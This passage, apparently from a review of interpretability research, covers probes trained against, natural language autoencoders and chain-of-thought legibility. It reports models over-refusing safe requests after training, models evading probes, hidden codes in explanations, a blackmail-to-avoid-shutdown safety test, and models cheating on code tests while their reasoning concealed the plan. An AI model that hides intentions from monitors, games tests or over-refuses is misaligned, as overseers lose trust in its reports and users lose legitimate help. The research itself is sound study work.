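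An experiment on harmful answers gave similar results. When training passed gradients through the probe's score, the original probe's AUC fell from 0.87 to about 0.6 within 50 updates. After 400 updates on one model, it was 0.30, so the probe usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones, but new probes still reached at least 0.83. When training used the same probe's score only as a reward, the probe's AUC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86.

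Protecting the probe doesn't guarantee good behaviour. In the same experiment, Fel and colleagues scored answers with an unchanging copy of the original model, and harmfulness fell from about 0.7 to 0.01, where 1 is the most harmful. But the trained models also refused 14 to 20 percent of safe requests, and longer training produced repeated refusals and long moralising passages that scored well. The researchers don't know whether their mostly favourable results will hold for the largest commercial models or for longer training.

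### When the training instrument reads clean

In *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) trained image classifiers on digits with misleading grey squares. They compared the explanation used in training with others by measuring how much of the squares each one highlighted. Grad-CAM finds influential regions using one of the network's later layers, while LIME hides parts of the image and records how the output changes.

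| Explanation | No penalty | Penalty on input gradients | Penalty on Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 23.1% | 0.0% | 11.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 38.7% | 13.3% | 1.5% |
| LIME | 59.8% | 32.1% | 33.3% |

Each penalty worked best on the explanation it targeted. The paper concludes that the networks still relied partly on the squares. But the input-gradient penalty raised accuracy on images with random squares from 78.9 to 98.8 percent, matching a network trained without squares, so much of what LIME still highlighted may have been an error in the explanation. Neither the 0.0 percent reading nor the 32.1 percent reading was enough to establish whether the network still relied on the squares.

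Results on skin images are harder to judge because there was no comparable test set without the misleading cue. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, compared six correction methods on these images, and none improved accuracy. After training with one penalty, Grad-CAM's highlighting of the forbidden area fell from 35.2 to 5.4 percent, while LIME's rose from 63.6 to 67.4 percent. A reviewer who saw only the Grad-CAM images would have thought the correction had worked.

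Even when a correction helps, the explanation may not show how much it helped. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks to ignore regions that experts had marked as irrelevant. The networks did better on data that differed from the training data, but the improvement wasn't closely related to how far their explanations had shifted towards the relevant regions.

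A clean reading from the instrument used in training is weak evidence that a model has stopped relying on a forbidden feature. Suppose half of all models rely on the feature, and the instrument gives a clean reading for 99 percent of the models that don't and 10 percent of those that do. A clean reading then raises the probability that a model doesn't rely on the feature from 50 to 91 percent. If training against the instrument increases the 10 percent to 95 percent and the other figures stay the same, a clean reading raises that probability only to 51 percent.

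A new probe gives better evidence of what the activations contain, but to test whether the model relies on a feature, researchers still have to change the feature itself, as Fel and colleagues did by showing each test bird on both backgrounds.

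## Rewriting text descriptions of a model's internal state

A probe tests only for what its makers chose, such as whether an X-ray shows a chest drain. In May 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a method that describes an activation in ordinary English without needing a chosen question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) calls the method a natural language autoencoder (NLA). The descriptions are readable but contain stray fragments and claims that contradict each other, so a reviewer may want to clean them up. Editing them does not change the model, but the cleaner text may convey less about the activation.

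### From activation to text and back

An NLA involves three copies of one language model. The target model is the copy under study, and it stays fixed. The other two copies learn to translate its activations:

1. The target model reads some text, and researchers record its activation at one layer for one token (a word or part of a word).
2. The activation verbalizer receives this activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes an explanation a few short paragraphs long.
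3. The activation reconstructor reads only the explanation and outputs an estimate of the original activation.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error in its estimate, and rewards the verbalizer for explanations that lead to small errors.

Without initial training, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies using descriptions written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Claude read snippets of text and described what a language model might be thinking about at the end of each. The verbalizer learned to write these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor learned to recover activations from the descriptions. In the main training, they penalized the verbalizer for drifting far from the style of these descriptions.

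The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, h̄ is the mean activation, and ‖ ‖² is the squared distance. Always guessing the mean gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If the average squared distance from the mean is 0.5 and the average squared error is 0.15, FVE is 0.7. In Anthropic's experiments, FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after training.

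Like completeness, FVE measures what a trained network can recover from an explanation, which may differ from what a person can learn from it. *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, in which Chalnev independently developed a similar method, explains that the reward goes to any text that puts the reconstructor in a state like the original, whether or not the text describes that state. For a maths problem where Alice gave apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles. Yet when Chalnev turned descriptions back into activations, the closest match among 1,000 candidates was the right one 95.7 percent of the time.

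### What a rewrite removes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote finished explanations in several ways and measured how far FVE fell. They were looking for hidden coding, in which a text carries information that its plain meaning doesn't express. Paraphrasing an explanation, shuffling its bullet points or translating it into French lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. If the verbalizer had hidden information in its exact wording or the order of its points, these edits should have destroyed that information.

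Rewriting an explanation for coherence, or summarising it in two or three sentences, lowered FVE substantially, and this loss may have grown late in training. The researchers don't regard this as clear evidence of hidden coding, because both edits remove information. The coherence rewrite removes contradictory claims, and the summary keeps only part of the content.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, ran similar tests on a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. The score in this table is 0 for a reconstruction no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one:

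| Change to the explanation | Score | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
| Hide function words, such as "the" | 0.72 | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 | 83% |
| Shuffle all the words | 0.32 | 37% |
| Hide content words | 0.04 | 4% |

The reconstructor evidently depends on what the content words mean and how they fit together. This supports Anthropic's view that a summary scores badly because it omits content.

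The information a reader loses is harder to measure. Contradictions can be informative. One of Chalnev's descriptions suggested that there were 5, 6 or 10 apples, so a reader can see that the number is a guess. A rewrite that kept only "6" would be easier to read, but the reader could mistake the guess for a fact about the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims recurring in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so an editor who merged those explanations and cut the repeats would also remove a sign of reliability.

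But some of what a summary omits may matter little to a reader. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports that the final paragraph of a typical explanation, which describes the last token, accounts for most of the reconstruction. Removing it drastically lowers the reconstruction score, while removing the other two paragraphs has almost no effect. A summary that kept the topic but left out the last token could therefore have a very low FVE and still be useful to someone who only wanted the topic. To find out what readers lose when an explanation is tidied, researchers would have to test them on both the original and the tidied version.

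### Codes that survive paraphrasing

The paraphrase test can also miss a hidden code. Suppose a verbalizer writes "cat" whenever an activation concerns dogs, and "dog" whenever it concerns cats, and the reconstructor has learned to swap them back. Changing "cat" to "feline" leaves the code intact, and FVE stays high even though the explanation names the wrong animal. Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* that every reconstruction score stays the same if the verbalizer relabels its explanations consistently and the reconstructor undoes the relabelling. No such score can therefore guarantee that readers will understand the text correctly.

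Dingeto found codes like this in small models trained on made-up stories. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, but the explanation put her at a market with a mirror. Changing "mirror" to another object made the reconstruction worse, so the reconstructor was using the false word. Codes appeared in all five standard training runs. To confirm that they were private to each pair, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately. For the parts of the story that carried codes, the share of words the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent.

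The evidence from full-sized language models is weaker. Denamganaï also swapped reconstructors, using the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For Qwen, a reconstructor from the other NLA did no worse than the original at separating true accounts of a conversation from false ones. Gemma's own reconstructor did better than the swapped one on some tests, which suggests some private conventions.

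### Why the writing gets worse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that writing quality declined steadily during training, while FVE rose. They weren't surprised, because nothing in the reward favours good writing. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled even though FVE increased. They expect any NLA to develop hidden coding with enough training, although they haven't seen this in their main runs.

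Part of the decline may come from basing the verbalizer's reward on the logarithm of the error, which the researchers did to keep a few very large errors from dominating training. They later scaled all activations to the same length, which made the logarithm unnecessary. In informal experiments without it, writing quality and coherence were substantially higher at the same FVE, though training was slower and results on some tests of the explanations were slightly worse. These experiments suggest that accurate reconstruction doesn't require all of the loss in legibility.

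Readability also depends on the warm start, because the explanations keep the style of Claude's descriptions. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers edited those descriptions, first by adding the same sentence to each one, saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer learned to repeat the sentence, but the main training removed it within the first 100 of about 780 steps. The sentence used up limited space and gave no information about any particular activation.

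The researchers then had Claude write false descriptions. An NLA warm-started on them reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one with a normal warm start. But a language model judged only 0.7 percent of its claims about the text plausible, compared with 7.6 percent for the normal NLA. The false descriptions still almost always quoted the last word correctly, which may help explain the high FVE. Training removed useless additions but did little to correct false statements.

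Rewarding accuracy directly has a different drawback. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had a language model check the verbalizer's claims and penalised false ones throughout training. This reduced false claims, but mainly by making the text vaguer. For a passage about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the ordinary NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained for accuracy described an academic event or presentation involving Korean language or culture, probably in a university setting, without naming a university.

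Applying the accuracy reward only in a short final phase worked better. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and a vagueness rating rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. The one clear loss was that the NLA became less likely to mention concepts the researchers had added to the activations.

Bazzani and Mossing also found that longer training can make explanations less useful while reconstruction improves. Scores on every test improved during the first 100 of 500 steps. After that, the explanations became worse at revealing when a book was written and how the model had solved a maths problem. They suggest that details more helpful for reconstruction had crowded out this information. FVE was still rising, so it would not have shown this decline.

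### False claims and what they contribute

Many specific claims in NLA explanations are wrong. For Anthropic's NLA on Claude Opus 4.6, 64 percent of claims about the theme of a text were accurate, but only 28 percent of claims about named entities and 24 percent of claims about details were. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. But in the Qwen experiment with a normal warm start, the share of plausible claims fell from 21 to 7.6 percent.

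Deleting false claims from an explanation can also remove useful information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. It rose more when they deleted true claims than false ones, but deleting false claims related to the text raised it more than deleting unrelated ones. For example, one explanation said that a text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a specific historical source. The text didn't mention it but was about Korean historical records, so the false claim still indicated the right subject. An editor who deleted it without adding "Korean historical records" would correct an error but could also lose that information.

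These were average effects, and they were too noisy for the reconstructor to check facts reliably. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that reconstruction may reward closeness to the right subject, with true claims being the closest on average, so the results don't show that it rewards truth. The paper also notes that the deleted claims were all about the input text, so the test can't show whether claims about the model's reasoning, which an auditor most needs, are true.

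Dingeto used minimal edits to change the meaning of 1,517 specific claims instead of deleting them. Only about 2 percent of these edits noticeably affected the reconstruction. The true figure is probably higher, because the test often misses information that the explanation does convey. But a high reconstruction score apparently provides little evidence that any particular detail is right.

Denamganaï tested what a reader can learn from the explanations by having a language model read one and try to pick out a true account of a conversation from versions with one or two altered claims. The baseline was the model's score when it read an explanation of an unrelated conversation. For Qwen, the right explanation closed 12 percent of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, and for Gemma it closed about 25 percent. Reading the conversation itself closed 92 to 100 percent.

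An auditor can get facts about the conversation from the transcript, but the transcript doesn't settle whether a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer. Denamganaï therefore also tested whether the explanations conveyed this. A linear probe could find the information in the activation, but the explanations never mentioned the hint, and their readers recovered little of the information.

Even so, the explanations can give useful leads. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and NLA explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This led researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, recommends reading explanations for their themes and checking findings by other methods. It also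 reports that an AI auditor with an NLA found the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, without access to its training data. With other tools, the auditor succeeded less than 3 percent of the time.

### Turning an edited description back into an activation

Editing an NLA explanation doesn't change the target model, because the verbalizer writes it from a copy of the activation. In one safety test, Claude had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It chose not to and never said it suspected a test, but an NLA explanation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Deleting that line would make the record look more reassuring but wouldn't change how Claude behaves in the next test.

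An edit affects the model only if someone converts it back into an activation and adds it to the model's own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this while Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and the explanation at the line break suggested that Claude planned to end the second with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" throughout the explanation. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

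Δ = reconstruction from edited text − reconstruction from original text

new activation = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

The second formula adds a step in the direction of the edit, and α sets its size relative to the original activation. Because the researchers added only the difference, the model kept the parts of its activation that the explanation didn't capture.

The edit worked about half the time. Once α reached 0.5, Claude stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5. The researchers suggest that Opus may hold its plan mainly at another layer or across several tokens, or that the reconstruction was too inaccurate.

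This method would also carry over any side effects of tidying. A coherence rewrite lowers FVE, so the tidied text produces a different activation from the original, even if the editor meant only to improve the writing. Someone who tidied an explanation while changing "rabbit" to "mouse" would add the effects of both edits to the model.

The rabbit edit might have worked simply by making the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked Claude for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and Claude almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and added the resulting direction at a single token. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random direction. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt.

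Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation correctly described Claude's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, that the added direction may work like an extra instruction that even numbers earn a penalty. The experiment would then show that the activation influences the choice, but not that the explanation was right to describe it as a belief.

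In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) used edited explanations to change how a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, reasons about maths. Vitenko started with explanations of the model's internal state at 35 places in one solution where it was about to question its work, often with a word such as "Wait". The last paragraph of each explanation predicted what the model would write next. Vitenko replaced it with a fixed prediction that the solution would simply continue, converted the edits into activations and averaged the differences to get a single direction. Adding this direction at paragraph breaks shortened the model's answers to school maths problems by 45.8 percent, while accuracy fell by only 0.82 points. On competition problems, where checking is more useful, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points, including in larger models.

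The wording of an edit did not reliably predict its effect. Subtracting the "continue" direction made the model express more doubt, but a direction built by writing doubt into the explanations did not. Vitenko also didn't test whether the NLA's explanations were necessary, so generic sentences about continuing or checking might have worked as well. The NLA fit the model's written reasoning poorly, with an FVE of 0.30, compared with 0.63 on web and chat text.

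## Making a language model's written reasoning readable

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It differs from the descriptions in the previous section because the model goes on to use it. The model writes one token at a time and computes each token from all the text so far, so changing the reasoning can change the answer.

Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and writes "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 4 = 68". If someone changes 68 to 86 before the model answers, it may give 426 instead of 408. Making the same change after the model has answered makes the written record wrong but doesn't affect the answer. Even the earlier change may have no effect, because the model can still read the question and may work out the product directly. The question is then a side channel around the reasoning, in the terms used for concept bottlenecks.

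To make a model's reasoning readable, people can edit a finished trace (the reasoning from one attempt), train a model on edited traces, or reward readable reasoning during training. Editing a finished trace affects one answer at most, while training changes how the model writes from then on. Companies already edit finished traces. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) left out models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet because their makers provide only summaries of the reasoning. Much of the research therefore uses open models.

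### Cutting reasoning off where it becomes unreadable

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, compared 14 reasoning models. Three open models, DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ, often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent final answers. The reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models was notably more legible. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to produce less legible reasoning.

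Another language model, GPT-4o, rated the legibility of each reasoning trace, giving higher scores to less legible text. According to *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, R1 attempted each of 100 graduate-level science questions three times, without the usual answer choices. Its traces averaged 4.30.

To test whether the unreadable parts mattered, Jose cut the reasoning off at a legibility threshold and had the models answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53 percent. This suggests that the models used the text after the cut, but the cut also stopped the reasoning before it was finished. Deleting the second half of a long calculation in plain English would also lower accuracy. A more direct test would replace the unreadable passage with a readable one that made the same points, or delete equally long passages from readable reasoning for comparison.

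Illegible reasoning might also predict errors without causing them, because hard problems could lead to both. Jose found that illegibility increased with difficulty. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions with 90 percent accuracy and 100 hard ones with 30 percent accuracy, whether or not its reasoning is legible. If 10 percent of the easy traces and 60 percent of the hard ones are illegible, accuracy is 39 percent for illegible traces and 72 percent for legible ones.

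Comparing many attempts at the same question avoids this problem. Jose collected 100 attempts at each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness, although on many individual questions the two were correlated, either positively or negatively. Jose also considers whether the strange text carries a hidden code, is a leftover habit that no longer serves a purpose, or is an accidental product of training.

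### The same model from another provider

Some of the strange text may have come from a faulty copy of R1. Anyone can run an open model, and Jose had used R1 through a hosting company called Targon. Nostalgebraist reran the experiment with Jose's code but used a different host, Novita:

| | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
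| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The Novita copy was more legible and more accurate. The gap was widest on questions where the Targon traces averaged 7 or more for illegibility, with 78 percent of Targon's answers wrong compared with 48 percent of Novita's. Nostalgebraist concludes that Targon had probably set the model up badly, and that the gibberish wasn't helping it reach the right answer. No official DeepSeek version of R1 was still available for comparison.

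Jose found this convincing and conceded that the paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims. Jose also reported feedback that GPT-4o had given inflated scores to some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. But Jose still thinks the paper's other experiments suggest that models get some use out of illegible text. Such text could be better for a model than no reasoning at all, even if readable reasoning would be better still. Nostalgebraist agrees that whether illegible text is better than no reasoning is a separate question from whether it is better than readable reasoning. Nostalgebraist suspects that the gibberish was better than neither, but tested only whether a more legible copy did better.

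*What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) also reports difficulty reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and describes the limits of using language models as judges. For example, a judge might mark down a Chinese word that makes sense in context. The evidence that R1 writes gibberish is therefore weak, and the 53 percent figure needs to be measured again on copies of the models that are known to work properly.

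### Training on tidier traces

Developers often train a small model on reasoning written by a larger one. If they tidied that reasoning first, the small model's own reasoning would be easier to read. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, tested whether tidied reasoning is also better training data. They used questions about which events happened at the same time, and provided facts containing the answer with each question.

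The researchers collected R1's reasoning for questions it had answered correctly. They then had GPT-4o-mini write a summary of each trace in under 100 words, and separately an explanation of the answer. A fourth set of traces came from a program that picked out the relevant facts, so its steps were always correct. They trained four models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters on each set, and asked 100 people to rate the traces. Each person saw only one type. These are some of the ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5 for the first two columns:

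| Training text | Could follow each step | Consistent with the given facts | Mental demand (lower is easier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's original reasoning | 3.46 | 3.34 | 4.65 |
| Summaries | 4.54 | 4.24 | 2.87 |
| Explanations | 4.28 | 4.29 | 2.92 |
| Traces from the program | 4.84 | 4.84 | 2.31 |

R1's original reasoning had the worst ratings but led to the highest accuracy in three of the four models. The traces from the program had the best ratings for clarity but led to lower accuracy than the summaries and explanations did.

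The edits changed the traces' content as well as their readability. A summary of under 100 words omits most of a long trace, perhaps including checks and false starts that a small model can learn from. The program's traces contain hardly any reasoning beyond the relevant facts. The experiment therefore shows that these edits can make training data less useful, but not that readable wording itself is harmful. To test that, researchers would have to rewrite each trace clearly while keeping all its steps.

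Bhambri and colleagues recommend using traces only to improve performance, and writing separate explanations for users. That would avoid the loss of accuracy, but the separate explanations might not be faithful, like others written after the fact. The study's raters couldn't have judged faithfulness, because they could only compare the reasoning with the facts in the question.

### Rewarding a single language

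Developers can also reward readability directly. DeepSeek did this after training R1-Zero, which earned rewards only for correct answers and for marking off its reasoning from its answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. However, its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, the company started with thousands of examples of more conversational reasoning, then added a reward for keeping to one language:

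language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

If English is the target language and 80 of 100 words are in English, the language consistency reward is 0.8. DeepSeek added this directly to the other rewards. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing. Moving from 80 percent English to all English then adds 0.2 points, so training would favour the move unless it lowered the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points.

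DeepSeek reported a small loss in performance from the language reward. The company trained a model with 7 billion parameters with and without the reward. The model mixed languages more and more during training without the reward. When the reward was added, it kept to one language, did about as well in mathematics and did slightly worse in coding. DeepSeek plots these results but doesn't state the size of the loss in its discussion, and it doesn't report the same comparison for R1 itself, which has 671 billion parameters. The company accepted the loss because people preferred the more readable text.

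We can't tell from this experiment why coding suffered. Mixing languages might have helped the model reason, or the extra reward might have competed with the reward for correct answers. The reason for the lower accuracy is easier to guess in *Think Natively* (2025), which trained a model to respond in the language of the question. Without the language reward, accuracy rose, but the model answered every question in English, presumably because it reasoned better in English. Those answers would be no use to a reader who doesn't know English.

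A language reward also measures only a small part of legibility. Random English words would earn the full reward, and so would a clear but false account of how the model reached its answer.

### Rewarding solutions that others can check

An earlier approach rewarded a model for writing solutions that a weaker model could check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used school mathematics problems. They first trained a model only to get correct answers. It became highly accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and made more mistakes.

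The researchers then set up a game between a large "prover" and a much smaller "verifier". The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover learns to convince the verifier in two roles, a helpful one rewarded for correct solutions and a sneaky one rewarded for incorrect solutions. The verifier then trains again on examples that include the prover's new solutions, and the game repeats. It becomes harder to convince the verifier with a solution that only looks right, so the helpful prover has to write solutions that the verifier can recognise as correct.

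By the end of training, contractors could judge the helpful solutions as well as they could judge solutions from before training. The prover had become substantially more accurate, but it was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a difference Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

"Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs" suggests that it may have overestimated how much accuracy a model loses when trained to write readable solutions, because the model had to use the same text to work out the answer and to prove it. One model could instead reason freely, and a second could rewrite the result as a clear solution. This may be enough for mathematics, since a reader can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it. It would help less when a model rejects a loan application, because the applicant wants that model's actual reasons.

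Kirchner and colleagues also warn that training pressure on the chain of thought may encourage a model to hide its intentions. Penalising reasoning that looks bad can remove the signs of a behaviour while the behaviour continues. Similarly, penalising an internal concept can lead the model to represent it in a way that a probe no longer detects.

### Do ordinary reward models favour legible reasoning?

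Developers often train language models with a reward model, a separate model that scores their outputs. If reward models already favored legible reasoning, developers would not need a special game to produce it. Roytburg and colleagues tested whether reward models do favor it, using 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 open models that had answered questions from mathematics competitions, graduate-level science and law school admission tests.

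They defined legibility as usefulness to a weaker model. They gave two small models the first part of a trace, asked them to finish the problem, and repeated this with longer and longer parts. The main score is the small models' average accuracy across all these cut-off points. For example, if their accuracy is 20, 40, 70 and 90 percent after a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the reasoning, the score is 55 percent. These are the results for six of the 12 models:

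| Model | Accuracy | Rank for usefulness to weaker models | Rank for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

More accurate models tended to write traces that were less useful to the small models, but the correlation was only −0.39, and Kimi was among the most accurate models and wrote some of the most useful traces. Usefulness was more strongly correlated with length, at 0.68. Longer traces were generally more useful because they left out fewer steps.

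A trace can help a weaker model without being pleasant for a person to read. R1 ranked third here, yet people in Bhambri and colleagues' study found its reasoning less clear than all the alternatives. The two studies used different questions and compared R1's traces with different things, but they suggest that developers who want legible reasoning have to decide who will read it.

On mathematics problems, the score also predicted how well small models could check a solution. When a small model flagged a solution as wrong, the flag was more likely to be correct if the solution came from a model with more useful traces. On science questions, this relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. Checking those answers often requires facts that a small model lacks, even when the trace sets out its steps clearly.

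The study's three reward models, two that scored whole responses and one that scored individual steps, didn't give higher rewards to more useful traces. On problems that all 12 models had solved, the correlation between a trace's reward and its usefulness was between −0.09 and 0.02. Training against reward models like these therefore probably wouldn't make reasoning more useful to weaker models unless developers made that a separate goal. The study had no human readers, so it doesn't show whether the reward models favour reasoning that people find clear.

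### Training with several listeners

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that trains a model, the speaker, by rewarding it when other models, the listeners, can follow its reasoning to the same answer. The method cuts the speaker's reasoning after 25, 50 and 75 percent of the lines and gives each shortened version to three listeners, which continue the reasoning and answer. The speaker earns one point each time a listener reaches the speaker's own answer, up to nine points per reasoning trace.

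A wrong answer can still earn full marks if the reasoning leads the listeners to it. A second stage therefore trains the speaker on correct answers. This stage computes the error only on the words of the answer, so it doesn't directly teach the speaker to reason in a particular way.

To test faithfulness, they added a hint such as "I think the answer is Option A" to questions. If the hint changed the speaker's answer, they checked whether its explanation mentioned the hint. They also had an AI judge rate how legible the reasoning was. These are averages over four sets of reasoning problems for one speaker, Qwen3-14B:

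| Training | Accuracy | Mentioned the hint | Legibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 93.2 |
| Correct answers only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 91.1 |
| Agreement with listeners only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 94.7 |
| Both in a single reward | 49.8% | 63.7% | 93.2 |
| Agreement first, then correct answers | 53.0% | 68.4% | 94.1 |

Training only for correct answers made the reasoning less legible and less faithful, while training only for agreement lowered accuracy. Combining the two in a single reward stalled progress on correctness. The two-stage method improved all three measures compared with the untrained model, but its accuracy was still a point lower than with training for correctness alone. The differences in legibility were small, and no people rated the traces.

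When the researchers made the speaker answer after seeing only part of its own reasoning, they found that the two-stage method generally made it more dependent on the later parts. Errors inserted into the reasoning also affected its answers more. These results suggest that the method's main effect wasn't to make the speaker state its answer in the first few lines, which could raise its score because the listeners could copy it. Three copies of the same listener improved faithfulness less than a varied group did, and a single randomly chosen listener barely improved accuracy or faithfulness.

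Sivakumaran and colleagues also tried rewarding the speaker directly for mentioning hints. It then mentioned them 78.4 percent of the time, more than with any other method. But accuracy fell to 46.4 percent, and its answers depended less on its reasoning than they had before training. Anyone who judged the versions only by how often they mentioned hints would have chosen this one, even though its reasoning was the poorest guide to its answers in most of the other tests.

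### Sending the answer through the reasoning

Developers can also change which parts of a response the model learns from, without rewarding any particular kind of writing. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, treat an unfaithful chain of thought as one that the answer bypasses. If P is the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer, they want

I(P;A|C) ≈ 0

so that anything in the prompt that affects the answer also appears in the reasoning. This resembles the earlier test for whether a list of concepts is complete. Suppose a hint decides between two equally likely answers and the reasoning never mentions it. Someone who has read the reasoning can still gain 1 bit about the answer by reading the prompt. If the reasoning makes clear which answer the hint favours and that the model will follow it, the prompt adds nothing.

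A model might write the reasoning without using it, so Jia and colleagues also require that the reasoning contains enough information to predict the answer, and that changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Their most consistent method, CoT Gradient, keeps the usual rewards but lets only reasoning-token positions contribute directly to changes in the model's weights. This gives training less opportunity to strengthen a direct route from the prompt to the answer.

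In one experiment, a small model learned arithmetic from questions with a hint that was right 75 percent of the time. With ordinary training, it increasingly followed wrong hints but rarely mentioned them. CoT Gradient made it mention hints much more often and raised its accuracy when the hint was wrong.

In another experiment, models had to repair faulty computer code and could cheat by listing the expected output for each visible test. They learned to cheat with every training method. After ordinary training, their reasoning almost never revealed the plan and instead described a genuine search for the error. After training with CoT Gradient, it revealed the plan much more often. The model would still cheat, but a reviewer would have a better chance of catching it.

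The third experiment used ordinary mathematics problems, with no hints in training. The model trained with CoT Gradient was as accurate as the one trained with the usual method. When the researchers later added wrong hints, both models followed them about equally often, but the CoT Gradient model's reasoning mentioned the hint in about 90 percent of these cases. With the usual method, such mentions became rarer over time. Faithfulness therefore improved with no visible loss of accuracy, although the largest model in any of these experiments had 12 billion parameters. The study didn't measure whether the reasoning became easier to read.

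### Is unreadable reasoning avoidable?

Some researchers think that odd reasoning text comes from avoidable training choices and that capable models don't need it. They point out that many capable models write in fairly ordinary language, and that much of the apparent code resembles the notes people make while working quickly. Some of these abbreviations are also inefficient. Shortening "Dog" to "Dg" can turn one token into two, so a model that does this is more likely to be copying human habits than inventing a compact language. If these researchers are right, developers could prevent most of the problem by starting from clear examples and fixing faults in training. Nostalgebraist's result fits this view, because the more legible copy of R1 was also more accurate.

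Others reply that a reward for correct answers does nothing to keep a model's writing readable. Its style can drift even without any benefit, and familiar words can take on new meanings, which a check for plain English would miss. R1-Zero mixed languages under such rewards, and Kirchner and colleagues' model became largely unintelligible. Clear reasoning from a commercial model isn't strong evidence against such drift, because its developer may have trained the reasoning to look clear, perhaps by accident, without publishing the details.

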